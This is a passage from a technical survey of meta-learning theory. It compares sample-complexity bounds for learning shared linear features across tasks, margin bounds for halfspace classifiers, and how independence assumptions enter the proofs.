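The moment estimator can learn the subspace from a single example per task. Tripuraneni and colleagues remark that a constant number of examples from each of about $dk$ tasks is enough, but the condition in their theorem amounts to about $dk^2$ tasks when the heads are spread evenly. This agrees with the rate above, where the term $d/(\nu^2n^2T)$ becomes $dk^2/T$ for $n=1$. For $d=100$ and $k=5$, that is 2,500 tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

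Because the moment estimator relies on Gaussian inputs and linear labels, Even and Massoulié ask whether their more general estimator also works with one example per task. They study noiseless regression where all task vectors have the same known length. The estimator accepts any subspace in which every task has a vector that fits its example and is not too long.

Such a test rejects wrong subspaces very slowly. Suppose all task vectors have length 1 and the wrong subspace is orthogonal to the true one. The label $y$ is then a standard normal variable. The shortest vector in the wrong subspace that fits the example has length $|y|/r$, where $r$ is the length of the input's projection onto that subspace, typically about $\sqrt k$. The task rules out the subspace only if $|y| > r$, which happens for about one task in 13 when $k=5$, one in 99 when $k=10$, and one in 4,300 when $k=20$.

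The probability of rejection thus falls exponentially with $k$, so the number of tasks must grow exponentially with $k$. Even and Massoulié prove that with fewer tasks, the estimator may return a subspace orthogonal to the true one with probability at least 7/8. They also show that a number of tasks of order $d\ln d$ times a factor exponential in $k$ is enough. The argument extends to any $n$ clearly below $k$. The lower bound applies only to this estimator, since the moment estimator succeeds with far fewer tasks by using the known distribution of the inputs.

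### The requirements side by side

The table gives orders of magnitude for evenly spread heads, ignoring constants and logarithms. The numbers in brackets are for $d=100$ and $k=5$.

| Method | Examples per task | Examples in total | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any method | – | $dk$ (500) | Gaussian inputs |
| Moment estimator, 2020 | 1 | $dk^2$ (2,500) | Gaussian inputs |
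| Balanced gradient descent, 2020 | $k^4$ (625) | $dk^4$ (62,500) | $T\le d$; a local minimum in a bounded region |
| Alternating minimisation, 2021 | $k^2$ (25) | $dk^2$ (2,500) | Partly aligned starting subspace |
| Averaged moments, 2024 | $k$ (5) | $dk$ (500) | Same input covariance in all tasks |
| Best fit of rank $k$, 2025 | $k$ (5) | $dk$ (500) | May be NP-hard to compute |
| Best fit of rank $k$, 2025 | 1 | Exponential in $k$ | No noise |
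| Convex relaxation of the best fit, 2025 | $\sqrt{dk}$ (22) | $d\sqrt{dk}$ (2,200) | $T$ well above $d$ |
| Two-phase gradient descent, 2026 | $dk$ (500) | $dk^2$ (2,500) | At least $k$ tasks |
| Rescaled least squares, 2026 | $d$ (100) | $dk$ (500) | At least $k$ tasks; well-conditioned inputs |

The convex relaxation limits the sum of the singular values instead of the rank, which makes the problem easy to solve. It requires $\sqrt{dk}$ examples per task, the geometric mean of the $d$ needed when each task is learned separately and the $k$ needed for the best fit under the rank limit.

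The measured requirements follow a different order. Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Few-shot Multi-Task Learning of Linear Invariant Features with Meta Subspace Pursuit*, simulated the case $d=100$, $k=5$ with noise of variance 1. Their method, Meta-SP, takes a gradient step for each task separately, stacks the task vectors into a matrix, keeps only its $k$ largest singular values, and repeats. They also tested ANIL, a relative of MAML. The table shows the total number of training examples needed to bring $\sin\theta$ down to 0.1 in one simulation.

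| Examples per task | Meta-SP | Alternating minimisation | ANIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60,000 | failed | 175,000 |
| 10 | 28,000 | 51,000 | 100,000 |
| 25 | 18,750 | 19,000 | 65,000 |
| 100 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |

For the two better methods, the total number of examples needed hardly changes between 25 and 100 examples per task, then rises steeply as $n$ approaches $k$. Alternating minimisation fails at $n=k$, where its heads fit every task perfectly. The moment estimators needed so much data that Zhang and colleagues left them out of the comparison, although their guarantees are among the best for tiny samples. The proved bound on Meta-SP's squared subspace error is of order $d/n$ and does not improve with more tasks, although the measured error does.

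### Variation inside and outside the subspace

Real tasks rarely share a subspace exactly. Datta, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization*, let the task vectors vary with variance 1 in each of $k$ shared directions and variance $\varphi$ in each of the others. They call $\varphi$ task diversity, which is almost the opposite of the condition that the training heads cover all shared directions. What matters in their results is the share of the total variation that lies inside the subspace,

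$$\frac{k}{k+\varphi(d-k)}.$$

The simulations used $d=100$, $k=10$ and 100 tasks of 50 examples each. With $\varphi=0.01$, 92% of the variation lies inside the subspace, and the method explained 92% of the variance of the labels on new tasks. With $\varphi=0.2$, the 90 directions outside the subspace hold 64% of the variation. The largest angle between the estimated and true subspaces was often close to 90 degrees, and the explained variance fell to 65%. Part of this drop would occur even if the subspace were known exactly, because a new task with a larger deviation from it is harder to learn.

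Datta and colleagues also held the total variation fixed while changing $\varphi$ and $k$ together. Subspace recovery got worse as the share of variation inside the subspace fell from 85% to 42% to 17%. Predictions were about equally good at 85% and 42%, and much worse at 17%. Total variation among tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much a learner can gain from them. Cai and colleagues' rate leads to a similar conclusion for variation inside the subspace, because a single direction in which the tasks vary little can dominate the error.

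### When more training data speed up learning on the new task

In all the bounds for frozen linear features, more training data can remove the error in the subspace but not the term $k/m$. With $k=5$ and 50 examples of the new task, the bound stays at 0.1 however large the training set is. Fukuchi and colleagues prove a result of a different kind, which is not limited to linear features. The error on a new task is at most of order

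$$\left(\frac{m}{\ln m}\right)^{-\beta^*+O(1/(\ln n)^{\gamma})},$$

where $\beta^*$ is the best exponent that the available representations allow on the hardest task and $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. As $n$ grows, the exponent approaches $\beta^*$, so each additional example of the new task becomes more useful.

The method chooses the representation that allows the simplest heads. Suppose the best head with $J$ parameters has a squared error of $J^{-2\alpha}$, and fitting it adds about $J\ln m/m$. Balancing the two gives an error of $(m/\ln m)^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$. With $m=100$, this is about 0.13 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.085 for $\alpha=2$. A representation with a larger $\alpha$ needs fewer parameters for the same accuracy. The learner estimates how complex a head each training task needs, and larger samples make these estimates more accurate.

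The improvement is slow. Even for $\gamma=1$, halving the correction to the exponent requires squaring $n$, for example from 1,000 to a million examples per task. The theorem also assumes that the class of representations is small in two senses, and Fukuchi and colleagues leave open the problem of constructing a class that meets both conditions. In their experiments, adding a penalty on head complexity to existing meta-learning methods consistently reduced the number of examples needed for new tasks.

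## 2022 to 2025: classification with a margin or a handful of examples per task

A binary classification label gives only the side of a boundary on which an input lies, whereas a label in the regression model of the last two sections measures how far the input lies along the task vector. Theorems for classification therefore often assume a margin, meaning that no example lies close to the boundary. Without a margin, a learner can still find shared features from very few examples per task, but it may need an enormous number of tasks. Linear classification has also become a test case for transformers trained on many sequences.

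### Halfspaces and margins

A halfspace classifier predicts $+1$ on one side of a hyperplane and $-1$ on the other. Without a threshold, it predicts the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$ for a weight vector $w$. The VC dimension of these classifiers grows with the dimension $d$ of $x$, so a bound that holds for every distribution needs at least on the order of $d$ examples.

Scale $w$ to length 1 and the inputs to length at most 1. The margin on an example $(x,y)$ is then $y\langle w,x\rangle$, the distance from $x$ to the plane, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. Suppose that halfspaces can label $q$ points in every possible way with a margin of at least $\gamma$. For each labelling, some $w$ satisfies

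$$\gamma q\le\sum_{i=1}^q y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\le\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^q y_ix_i\Big\|.$$

If we choose the labels by tossing coins, the average squared length on the right is at most $q$. Some labelling therefore gives a length of at most $\sqrt q$, so $\gamma q\le\sqrt q$ and $q\le1/\gamma^2$. Since $1/\gamma^2$ takes the place of $d$, halfspaces with a margin of 0.1 can label at most 100 points in every way, even in a million dimensions.

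Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor proved the first generalisation bound of this kind in 1999. For a halfspace that classifies all $n$ training examples with margin $\gamma$, their limit on the error is of order $\ln^2(n)/(\gamma^2n)$. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, found the exact rate. Let $\hat R_\gamma(w)$ be the fraction of training examples on which $w$ has a margin of at most $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $w$ and every $\gamma$ between $1/\sqrt n$ and 1 satisfy

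$$R(w)\le\hat R_\gamma(w)+c\left(\sqrt{\hat R_\gamma(w)\Big(\frac{\ln(e/\hat R_\gamma(w))}{\gamma^2n}+\frac{\ln(e/\delta)}n\Big)}+\frac{\ln(e\gamma^2n)}{\gamma^2n}+\frac{\ln(e/\delta)}n\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant that the theorem does not specify. With $\gamma=0.1$, 10,000 examples and no margin violations, the main term is $0.056c$. The best earlier bound, from 2020, has $\ln n$ in place of $\ln(e\gamma^2n)$, which gives $0.092c$.

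The proof gives another reason why $d$ drops out. The probability that a random linear map into $r$ dimensions changes a given product $\langle w,x\rangle$ by more than a fraction of $\gamma$ falls exponentially in $\gamma^2r$. Smaller changes don't alter the label of a point classified with margin $\gamma$, so about $1/\gamma^2$ dimensions are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. Rounding then leaves only about $e^{cr}$ different weight vectors, so the bound for a finite number of candidates applies. In earlier proofs, every prediction that rounding changed was treated as an error. Larsen and Schalburg show that rounding affects the sample and the true distribution in similar ways, so most of these errors cancel.

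A 2020 lower bound matches the theorem up to a constant. It shows that for some distributions, there is a reasonable chance that some halfspace has a gap this large. An algorithm that avoids such halfspaces could still do better.

### Margins across tasks

Maurer's 2006 multi-task bound was the forerunner of margin bounds for shared features. In his model, one linear map preprocesses the inputs of all tasks, and each task has its own halfspace on the mapped inputs. The bound depends on the margins, the size of the linear map and the spread of the inputs of all tasks combined, but not on $d$.

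A calculation with Rademacher averages shows when this kind of sharing helps. Suppose that the inputs have length 1 and spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, and that the shared map projects them onto $k$ dimensions. The complexity term for the average risk on the training tasks is then, up to a constant,

$$\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(\sqrt{\frac kd}+\sqrt{\frac kT}\Big)},$$

compared with $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ for separate learning. With $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and $T=1{,}000$, the expression in brackets is 0.2, so sharing has the same effect as five times as many examples per task. With $T\le k$ there is no gain.

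Guan, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Margin-Based Transfer Bounds for Meta Learning with Deep Feature Embedding*, prove a bound for new tasks with $q$ classes. Their margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin loss is 1 if this difference is zero or negative, falls linearly as the difference grows, and reaches 0 at a chosen value $\rho$. If $v$ is the VC dimension of the scoring functions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the transfer risk exceeds the average training loss by at most

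$$\frac q\rho\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{\sqrt T}\Big)(C_1\sqrt v+C_2)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

The bound holds simultaneously for all feature maps in a class, as long as the features stay frozen on the new task. For scores between $-1$ and 1, the constant $C_1$ is about 347. With five classes, 10 examples of each, $\rho=1$ and $v=1$, the $1/\sqrt n$ term alone is at least 245, although the loss never exceeds 1.

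The bound also has a less favourable form than that of Maurer and colleagues. Although $d$ does not appear, $v$ covers the scoring functions that all the feature maps can produce, so $v$ grows with the number of weights for a deep network. Since $\sqrt v$ also multiplies $1/\sqrt n$, adding tasks cannot offset what learning the features adds to the bound. On three image benchmarks, Guan and colleagues trained existing meta-learning methods with a margin loss and found them competitive with the usual versions. This supports training with margin losses but does not test the bound.

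### Sharing a few input coordinates

*Multitask Learning via Shared Features* (Bairaktari, Blanc and colleagues, 2023) studies a simpler kind of representation, which selects $k$ of the $d$ inputs. Every input is $+1$ or $-1$, and each task is a halfspace that uses only inputs from the same unknown set of $k$. For example, hospitals might predict different complications from the same few entries in a long medical questionnaire.

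Their margin condition is $|\langle\theta,x\rangle|\ge\gamma\|\theta\|$ for every $x$ that can occur in the data, where $\theta$ is the task's weight vector. The usual condition has $\gamma\|\theta\|\|x\|$ on the right-hand side. Every input vector here has length $\sqrt d$, so a margin of $\gamma$ under their condition is $\gamma/\sqrt d$ under the usual one. For example, suppose the label is a majority vote among nine of 10,000 inputs. The vote is never closer than 5 to 4 and $\|\theta\|=3$, so $\gamma=1/3$ however many irrelevant inputs there are. The usual margin is $1/300$, and using it as $\gamma$ in the single-task rate $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ gives 900,000 examples for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

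The condition is distribution-free in that it allows any distribution that stays away from the boundary. An earlier version of the work by Bairaktari, Blanc and colleagues (2022) required the margin to hold for all $2^d$ possible inputs. This excluded a majority vote among ten input bits, even if ties never occur in the data, because a tie is possible.

The learning algorithm extends AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak predictors into a strong one. The weak predictors are the single inputs. Each task starts with a score of zero for every example, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

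1. Give each example the weight $e^{-y\cdot\text{score}}$, so that wrongly classified examples count more.
2. For each input, compute its weighted correlation with the labels in every task, square it, and take the weighted average over tasks. Choose the input with the highest average.
3. Add this input to every task's score, with a coefficient that depends on how well it predicts that task's labels.

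Squaring the correlations allows an input to count in favour of the label in one task and against it in another.

A good input always exists. For one task with label $f(x)$, let $c_j$ be the correlation between the label and input $j$. The margin condition gives

$$\gamma\|\theta\|\le\mathbb E\,|\langle\theta,x\rangle|=\sum_j\theta_jc_j\le\sqrt k\,\|\theta\|\max_j|c_j|,$$

so some relevant input has a correlation of at least $\gamma/\sqrt k$. All tasks draw their relevant inputs from the same set of $k$, so at least one input has an average squared correlation of $\gamma^2/k^2$ or more. Each round therefore reduces the bound on the average training error by a factor of at least $1-\gamma^2/(2k^2)$, and about $(k^2/\gamma^2)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds are enough.

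The theorem requires, up to constants,

$$n\ge\frac{k^2\ln^2(1/\varepsilon)}{\gamma^2\varepsilon},\qquad nT\ge\frac{k^2\ln d\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\gamma^2\varepsilon}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}\varepsilon.$$

The number of examples per task does not depend on $d$, because the examples needed to find the relevant inputs are spread across all tasks. When the number of tasks is of order $\ln d$, the second condition adds almost nothing. The running time is of order $nTd\,(k^2/\gamma^2)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

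For the majority vote with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formulas give about 39,000 examples per task and 155,000 in total, so four tasks are enough. However, the proof is loose by a factor of $k$. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to $\sum_j\theta_jc_j$ shows that each task's squared correlations add up to at least $\gamma^2$, so the best input has an average squared correlation of at least $\gamma^2/k$. This reduces both numbers ninefold. Even then, trying every set of nine inputs would need only about $k\ln d/\varepsilon\approx830$ examples for a single task, but there are about $3\times10^{30}$ such sets, so at this size the advantage of boosting is in computing time.

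The guarantee covers the average error over the training tasks and cannot extend to the error on the worst task. If one task uses eight inputs that no other task uses, data from the other tasks gives no information about those inputs.

### A computational barrier

Bairaktari and colleagues also show that splitting the data among tasks can make learning much harder computationally, even when the data contain enough information. Their construction starts from learning a parity, a problem that seems to be hard, where the label depends on whether the number of $-1$ entries among $k$ unknown inputs of $d$ is even or odd. Brute force needs on the order of $k\ln d$ examples, while the best known fast algorithms need about $d^{1-1/k}$. For $d=10^6$ and $k=10$, these expressions equal about 138 and 251,000.

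The construction then adds a hidden solution. The labels of a small fraction of the examples each reveal one bit of a coded list of the relevant inputs. The code splits the list into $n+1$ pieces, $n$ of which are random strings, and all the pieces are needed to recover the list. A learner with enough examples of a single task collects every piece and recovers the list. In the multi-task version, each task has only $n$ examples and its own random strings, so no task can complete its list, and pieces from different tasks cannot be combined.

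Brute force still succeeds with few examples, but any fast multi-task algorithm that did so would also have to learn parities from few examples. The result depends on the unproved assumption that no fast algorithm can learn parities this way. It also holds for only one distribution of the added inputs, and Bairaktari and colleagues leave open whether a similar separation holds when the learner must handle every distribution.

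### What sharing saves without a margin

Aliakbarpour and colleagues drop the margin condition. In their main example, the representation is any linear map from $d$ inputs to $k$ features, and each head is a halfspace with a threshold on those features. They first count how much data the training tasks need, using the VC dimension of the class of all lists of $T$ such classifiers with a common representation. It is

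$$T(d+1)\ \text{ if }T\le k,\qquad\text{and of order }\ dk+kT\ \text{ if }T>k.$$

When $T\le k$, the representation can reserve one feature for each task's weight vector. Sharing the representation then doesn't restrict the classifiers, so it cannot reduce the data needed. When $T>k$, tasks have to reuse features.

The label a classifier gives to an input is the sign of a degree-2 polynomial in the $dk+kT+T$ unknown weights. A 1968 theorem of Hugh Warren limits how many sign patterns such polynomials can produce, so the VC dimension is at most $8(dk+kT+T)$.

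For $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and $T=1{,}000$, separate classifiers have a total VC dimension of 1,001,000, or 1,001 per task. The shared class has 21,000 weights and a VC dimension between 11,000 and 168,000, or between 11 and 168 per task. With only ten tasks, the VC dimension is 1,001 per task with or without sharing.

The total number of examples required, $nT$, is of order $\mathrm{VC}/\varepsilon^2$ in general and, up to a constant, at most $\mathrm{VC}\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ in the realisable case. No algorithm can guarantee an average error of at most 1/8 with probability 7/8 if $nT$ is less than a quarter of the VC dimension. For this class, the number of examples required per task follows Baxter's $a+b/T$ law, with matching upper and lower bounds for classification under any distribution.

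### Learning features from $k+2$ examples per task

Multi-task learning needs at least about $k/\varepsilon$ examples per task, because it must learn a good head for each one. A meta-learner only has to return a representation, and Aliakbarpour and colleagues show that $k+2$ examples per task are enough for this in the realisable case, where some representation allows a perfect head for every task.

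Learning is impossible in general with $k+1$ examples, because good and bad representations both fit such small samples perfectly (Section 1).

One more example changes this because of a theorem Paul Kirchberger proved in 1903. If no halfspace in $k$ dimensions separates a set of positive points from a set of negative ones, then some $k+2$ of the points cannot be separated either. In the plane, these four points might be three positive points around a negative one, or the corners of a square with positive points at two opposite corners and negative points at the other two. Aliakbarpour and colleagues call such a subset a non-realisability certificate. The non-realisability-certificate complexity of a class of heads is the smallest size that always suffices for a certificate. It can be much larger or much smaller than the VC dimension, but for halfspaces it is $k+2$, one more than the VC dimension.

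The learner uses only one fact about each training sample, which is whether some head on the candidate representation fits it without error. It returns a representation for which the answer is yes for all $T$ samples. The proof that this works has three parts:

1. Treat each task's whole sample as a single example with the label "can be fitted". The $T$ samples are i.i.d. draws, because the tasks are, so ordinary learning theory applies. Each representation defines one yes-or-no test, and the class of tests has a VC dimension of order at most $dkn$, up to logarithms. With enough tasks, a new task's sample of $k+2$ examples can almost always be fitted too.
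2. Suppose that the best head on some task has error $r>0$. Imagine $N=16(k+1)\ln(16/r)/r$ examples of that task. With probability at least 1/2, no head fits them all, and they then contain a certificate of size $k+2$.
3. The actual sample is a random choice of $k+2$ from these $N$ examples, so it is the certificate with probability at least $1/\binom N{k+2}$. A representation with a substantial error therefore fails the test at least occasionally, and a representation that almost never fails has a small error.

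The test gives very little information per task. Suppose the features are worthless and the labels behave like coin tosses. A halfspace can produce all but two of the $2^{k+2}$ ways to label $k+2$ points in general position, so only one sample in $2^{k+1}$ reveals that the representation is bad. That is one in 8 for $k=2$ and one in 2,048 for $k=10$.

Some tasks need even fewer examples. Suppose hospitals rank patients by the same unknown risk score, but each has its own threshold for admission. The score is a single feature, and each hospital's head admits patients who score above its threshold. If a hospital admitted one patient but not another, the correct score must rank the first above the second. Two examples per task are therefore enough, with a number of tasks of order $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 23,000 hospitals, ignoring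 constants.

The moment estimator for regression needs only one example per task but assumes Gaussian inputs, whereas the halfspace results hold for any distribution.

### The price in tasks

For halfspaces with $k+2$ examples per task and constant $\delta$, the number of tasks in the theorem is

$$T=dk^2\cdot O\left(\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}\varepsilon\right)^{k+2}.$$

With $k=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the expression in brackets is 23, and its fourth power is about 281,000. For $d=100$ this gives about 112 million tasks if the unspecified constant is 1. The constants in the proof give a much larger number. In step 2, $N$ is about 2,400, so there are about 1.5 trillion ways to choose four examples. The guaranteed chance of exposing a bad representation is then one in three trillion per task, which raises the requirement to around $5\times10^{16}$ tasks. In the example with coin-toss labels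 the chance is one in 8, which suggests that typical problems need far fewer tasks than the proof requires. The exponent is a more basic difficulty, since for $k=10$ the factor of 281,000 becomes $2\times10^{16}$.

More examples per task remove the exponential. The table gives the requirements for $d=100$, $k=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, with every constant set to 1.

| Method | Assumption | Examples per task | Tasks | Examples in total |
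|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether each sample can be fitted | Realisable | $k+2=4$ | 112 million | 450 million |
| The same test on larger samples | Realisable | $k\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\approx46$ | $dk^2\ln^2(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2\approx212{,}000$ | 10 million |
| Lowest average training error | None | $(k+\ln(1/\varepsilon))/\varepsilon^2\approx430$ | about $dk^2/\varepsilon^4$, or 20 million with logarithms | 9 billion |
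| Store all samples and rerun a multi-task learner | None | $k\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2\approx460$ | $d=100$ | 46,000 |

The last method is the conversion from Section 1, which returns no reusable representation. Aliakbarpour and colleagues leave open whether a learner that does return one can match its bounds, so the gap may come from the proof techniques rather than from an inherent difficulty in producing a representation.

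Conversely, a meta-learner can learn $T$ fixed tasks by training on $T$ random draws, with replacement, from the list of tasks. Each draw of a task needs fresh examples, but with high probability no task is drawn more than about $2\ln T$ times. Multi-task learning therefore needs at most about $2\ln T$ times as many examples per task as the meta-learner, plus those for fitting each task's head.

The method with $k+2$ examples assumes the realisable case, which is a strong assumption. If even a few labels are wrong, the true representation will fail the test on some samples, and there may be no representation that passes them all. Although the training samples are small, fitting the head for a new task still takes roughly $(k+1)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, or 300 in this case. Aliakbarpour and colleagues nevertheless see a use for the result in large pretrained models, whose developers increasingly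 add small data sources from many groups of people. A few examples from each of many groups can improve the shared features for everyone, including groups with plenty of data.

### When fitting the training data is enough

The certificate condition is sufficient for learning from small samples, but not always necessary. *On the ERM Principle in Meta-Learning* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a large group of methods. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing whatever has the lowest training error. As in Baxter's model, the learner chooses one hypothesis space from a family. The problem is realisable, and the family contains finitely many spaces, each with finite VC dimension. An ERM learner may return any space that fits all $T$ training samples perfectly, and the theorems concern the worst such choice.

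With $M$ spaces of VC dimension at most $v$, the expected best-head risk of this choice is at most

$$\frac{2\ln M}T+C\,\frac{v\ln(n/v)+\ln M}n$$

for a universal constant $C$. For a million spaces and the 3,550 writers of FEMNIST, the first term is 0.008. The information-theoretic bound in Section 4 gave 0.044 for the same choice without assuming realisability.

Except for trivial families, no algorithm that returns a space from the family can improve the dependence on $T$. As with the rarely used direction in Section 5, a task that only some of the spaces can solve may appear with probability $1/T$ and be missing from the training data. The expected error is therefore at least of order $1/T$, however many examples each task has.

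The number of examples needed per task depends on a different quantity, the dual Helly number. This is the smallest $n$ such that, for every space $F$ in the family, any set of labelled examples that $F$ cannot fit but some other space in the family can has a subset of at most $n$ examples that $F$ cannot fit. The definition resembles that of the certificate complexity, but it ignores sets that no space in the family can fit, which makes the condition on the number of examples per task exact.

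If the dual Helly number is finite, that many examples per task are enough for the error to vanish as the number of tasks grows. If it is infinite, the number of examples per task, $n$, must also grow without limit, and the error with infinitely many tasks is at best of order $1/n$ and at worst of order $\ln n/n$. Alon and colleagues also prove a version for any tolerated error $\varepsilon$, which considers only the sets on which $F$ has an error above $\varepsilon$. For halfspaces on $k$ linear features, with finitely many candidate representations, the dual Helly number is at most $k+2$.

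A small example illustrates both versions. Let the inputs be 1,000 items. One space contains the predictors that label exactly one item positive, and the other contains only the predictor that labels every item negative. Suppose that in every task all items are negative and equally likely. The best predictor in the first space then has an error of 1/1,000, but a sample that misses even one item cannot rule that space out. The dual Helly number is 1,000, so samples of fewer than 1,000 items never bring the worst-case error to zero, although an error of 1/1,000 requires no data.

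The example also shows that a guarantee in the limit of infinitely many tasks can be of little use for a real data set. With exactly 1,000 random examples per task, a sample contains all the items with a probability of about $10^{-432}$. By the theorem, enough tasks will eventually expose the first space, but nobody could collect that many. Alon and colleagues' condition determines which sample sizes can work in principle, but the number of tasks needed at those sizes can still be exponential, as in the bound for $k+2$ examples.

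The set of all linear representations is infinite, so the restriction to finitely many spaces excludes it. Aliakbarpour and colleagues' theorem covers linear representations because the class of yes-or-no tests has a finite VC dimension. No similar condition can determine whether learning is possible for every infinite family. Alon and colleagues construct a family in which each space corresponds to a finite set of numbers between 0 and 1 and consists of the predictors that label a single point in that set positive. Whether a learner that must return a space from this family can succeed depends on the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics.

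## Why the proofs assume independent data, and what each assumption does

Nearly all the theorems so far assume that the examples within each task are i.i.d., and most also assume that the tasks are i.i.d. draws from the meta-distribution $Q$. Both assumptions make averages concentrate around their expected values. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances between different terms. For independent terms the covariances are zero, so the average of $n$ terms with variance 1 has variance $1/n$, whereas if the terms are all copies of one another, the average has variance 1 for any $n$.

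One independence assumption concerns the average over a task's examples, and the other concerns the average over tasks. A guarantee for new tasks often does not need the first, and some theorems replace the second with a weaker condition.

### The step that needs independent examples

The uniform convergence proof in Section 2 uses coin tosses to choose which training examples to swap with their counterparts in an imaginary second sample. Baxter needs the examples to be independent for this step, but examples from different tasks may have different distributions because swaps only happen within a task.

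Without independence, an exchange can produce a sample that could never occur. Suppose a task's three labels are always equal, 000 or 111 with probability 1/2 each. If the first sample is 000 and the second is 111, exchanging only the middle labels gives 010 and 101, both of which have probability zero. Exchanging the two whole samples is still valid, but it leaves only one coin toss per task. With 1,000 tasks of 100 examples each, that is 1,000 tosses instead of 100,000, which makes the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality 100 times smaller.

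Stability bounds depend on a similar exchange, in which a fresh example replaces a training example. The rest of the sample must contain no information about the replaced example. If every example appears ten times, replacing one copy changes almost nothing because nine remain. The algorithm then seems very stable, even though its training loss can be far below its true loss.

In PAC-Bayes proofs, as Alquier points out, the i.i.d. assumption serves only to limit an exponential moment, through the factorisation mentioned in Sections 1 and 4:

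$$\mathbb E\Big[e^{c\sum_i U_i}\Big]=\prod_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[e^{cU_i}\big],$$

where $U_i$ is the difference between the expected and the observed loss on example $i$. Suppose each $U_i$ is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ with equal probability, $n=100$ and $c=0.1$. With independent examples, both sides equal 1.13. If the examples are copies, the left-hand side is 74. The line remains valid for independent examples with different distributions, in which case the bound limits their average risk. Any other limit on the left-hand side also leads to a PAC-Bayes bound, which is how researchers extend the method to mixing sequences and martingales.

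Information-theoretic bounds lose less. Jose and Simeone (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of the Impact of Task Similarity on Meta-Learning*, limit the within-task part of the average gap through the information that the fitted model $W$ carries about each single example $Z_i$ of a given task. For losses between 0 and 1, the limit is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(W;Z_i)}.$$

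This formula holds for dependent examples too, because it deals with one example at a time. Independence makes the limit small, because the $n$ amounts of information then add up to at most $I(W;S)$, the information about the whole sample, so the limit is at most $\sqrt{I(W;S)/(2n)}$. If the examples are copies of one another, each carries all the information and the limit is $\sqrt{I(W;S)/2}$. With 16 heads to choose from and 100 examples, these two limits are at most 0.12 and 1.18.

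In linear regression, the proofs require the average of $xx^\top$ over a task's inputs to be close to its expected value. Independent inputs ensure this once $n$ is well above $d$. But if 200 inputs in 100 dimensions arrive in runs of ten identical inputs, only 20 are distinct. The matrix then has rank at most 20, and the data contain no information about the other 80 directions.

The noise affects the estimate through the sum of the products $z_ix_i$. If the noise is independent of the inputs and both have mean zero, the variance of this sum depends on the product of their correlations. Correlation in the noise, however strong, therefore doesn't increase the variance if the inputs are independent of one another. If the inputs and the noise each have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours that decays geometrically with distance, the variance is about 9.5 times as large as for independent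 data.

The moment estimator of Section 5 averages $y^2xx^\top$ over all $nT$ training examples. Dependence within tasks does not bias this average, because each term keeps the same expected value, but it reduces the effective number of independent terms. In the running example of 20 tasks with 5,000 examples each, the guarantee relies on 100,000 independent examples, but there would be only 20 if each task's examples were copies of a single example.

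Without independence, learning may be impossible in the setting of Aliakbarpour and colleagues' theorem for halfspaces. The theorem treats the $k+2$ examples of a task as a random choice from a larger sample, and such a choice will sometimes expose a bad representation. If the examples are instead consecutive readings from a slowly changing process, those in the same task may always share a label. Every representation then fits them, so the learner cannot find a good one however many tasks it is given.

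### Scoring each task on held-back examples

A guarantee for new tasks requires none of these steps. As in Section 1, suppose the algorithm fits a head to some examples of each task and scores it on the rest, so that each task yields one number between 0 and 1. If the tasks are independent, so are these scores, even if the examples within a task depend on one another. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies with $T$ in place of $n$. For a fixed representation, $T=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, it limits the gap between the average score and its expected value to 0.014. If the algorithm chooses among a million representations, the limit rises to 0.030.

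Guan, Liu and Lu, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Modern Meta Learning Algorithms* (2022), generalise this idea. They treat a whole task, with its fitting and scoring examples, as a single example in ordinary learning, so theorems about single tasks become theorems about meta-learning. This gives the $1/\sqrt T$ rate mentioned in Section 4. If the loss also satisfies a curvature condition and the training error is close to zero, the bound is of order $\ln T/T$. They assume i.i.d. examples within each task only to show that the expected score equals the usual transfer risk.

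When examples are dependent, the expected score is the loss on the examples held back, so the split should imitate the way people will use the predictor. Suppose a series has variance 1 and the correlation between two values $h$ steps apart is $0.9^h$. The best linear prediction of a value from its two neighbours has a mean squared error of 0.10, while a forecast ten steps ahead has an error of 0.88. Holding back random points would give an error close to 0.10, which is far too low an estimate for someone forecasting ten steps ahead.

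The held-back score is also only an estimate, and the performance it estimates may be poor. A new task's head still has to be fitted to $m$ examples, and dependence among them usually makes it worse. Many algorithms fit and score on the same examples, which is also no longer safe when those examples are dependent. In the coin-toss example of Section 2, the better of the two constant predictors has a true error of 0.5. Its measured error is about 0.46 on 100 independent labels, but 0 on 100 copies of a single label.

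### How much information dependent examples carry

Between independent examples and copies, we can measure the loss of information by an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would estimate a quantity equally well. Take the mean of a series with variance 1 and correlation $\rho^h$ between values $h$ steps apart. The variance of the sample average is

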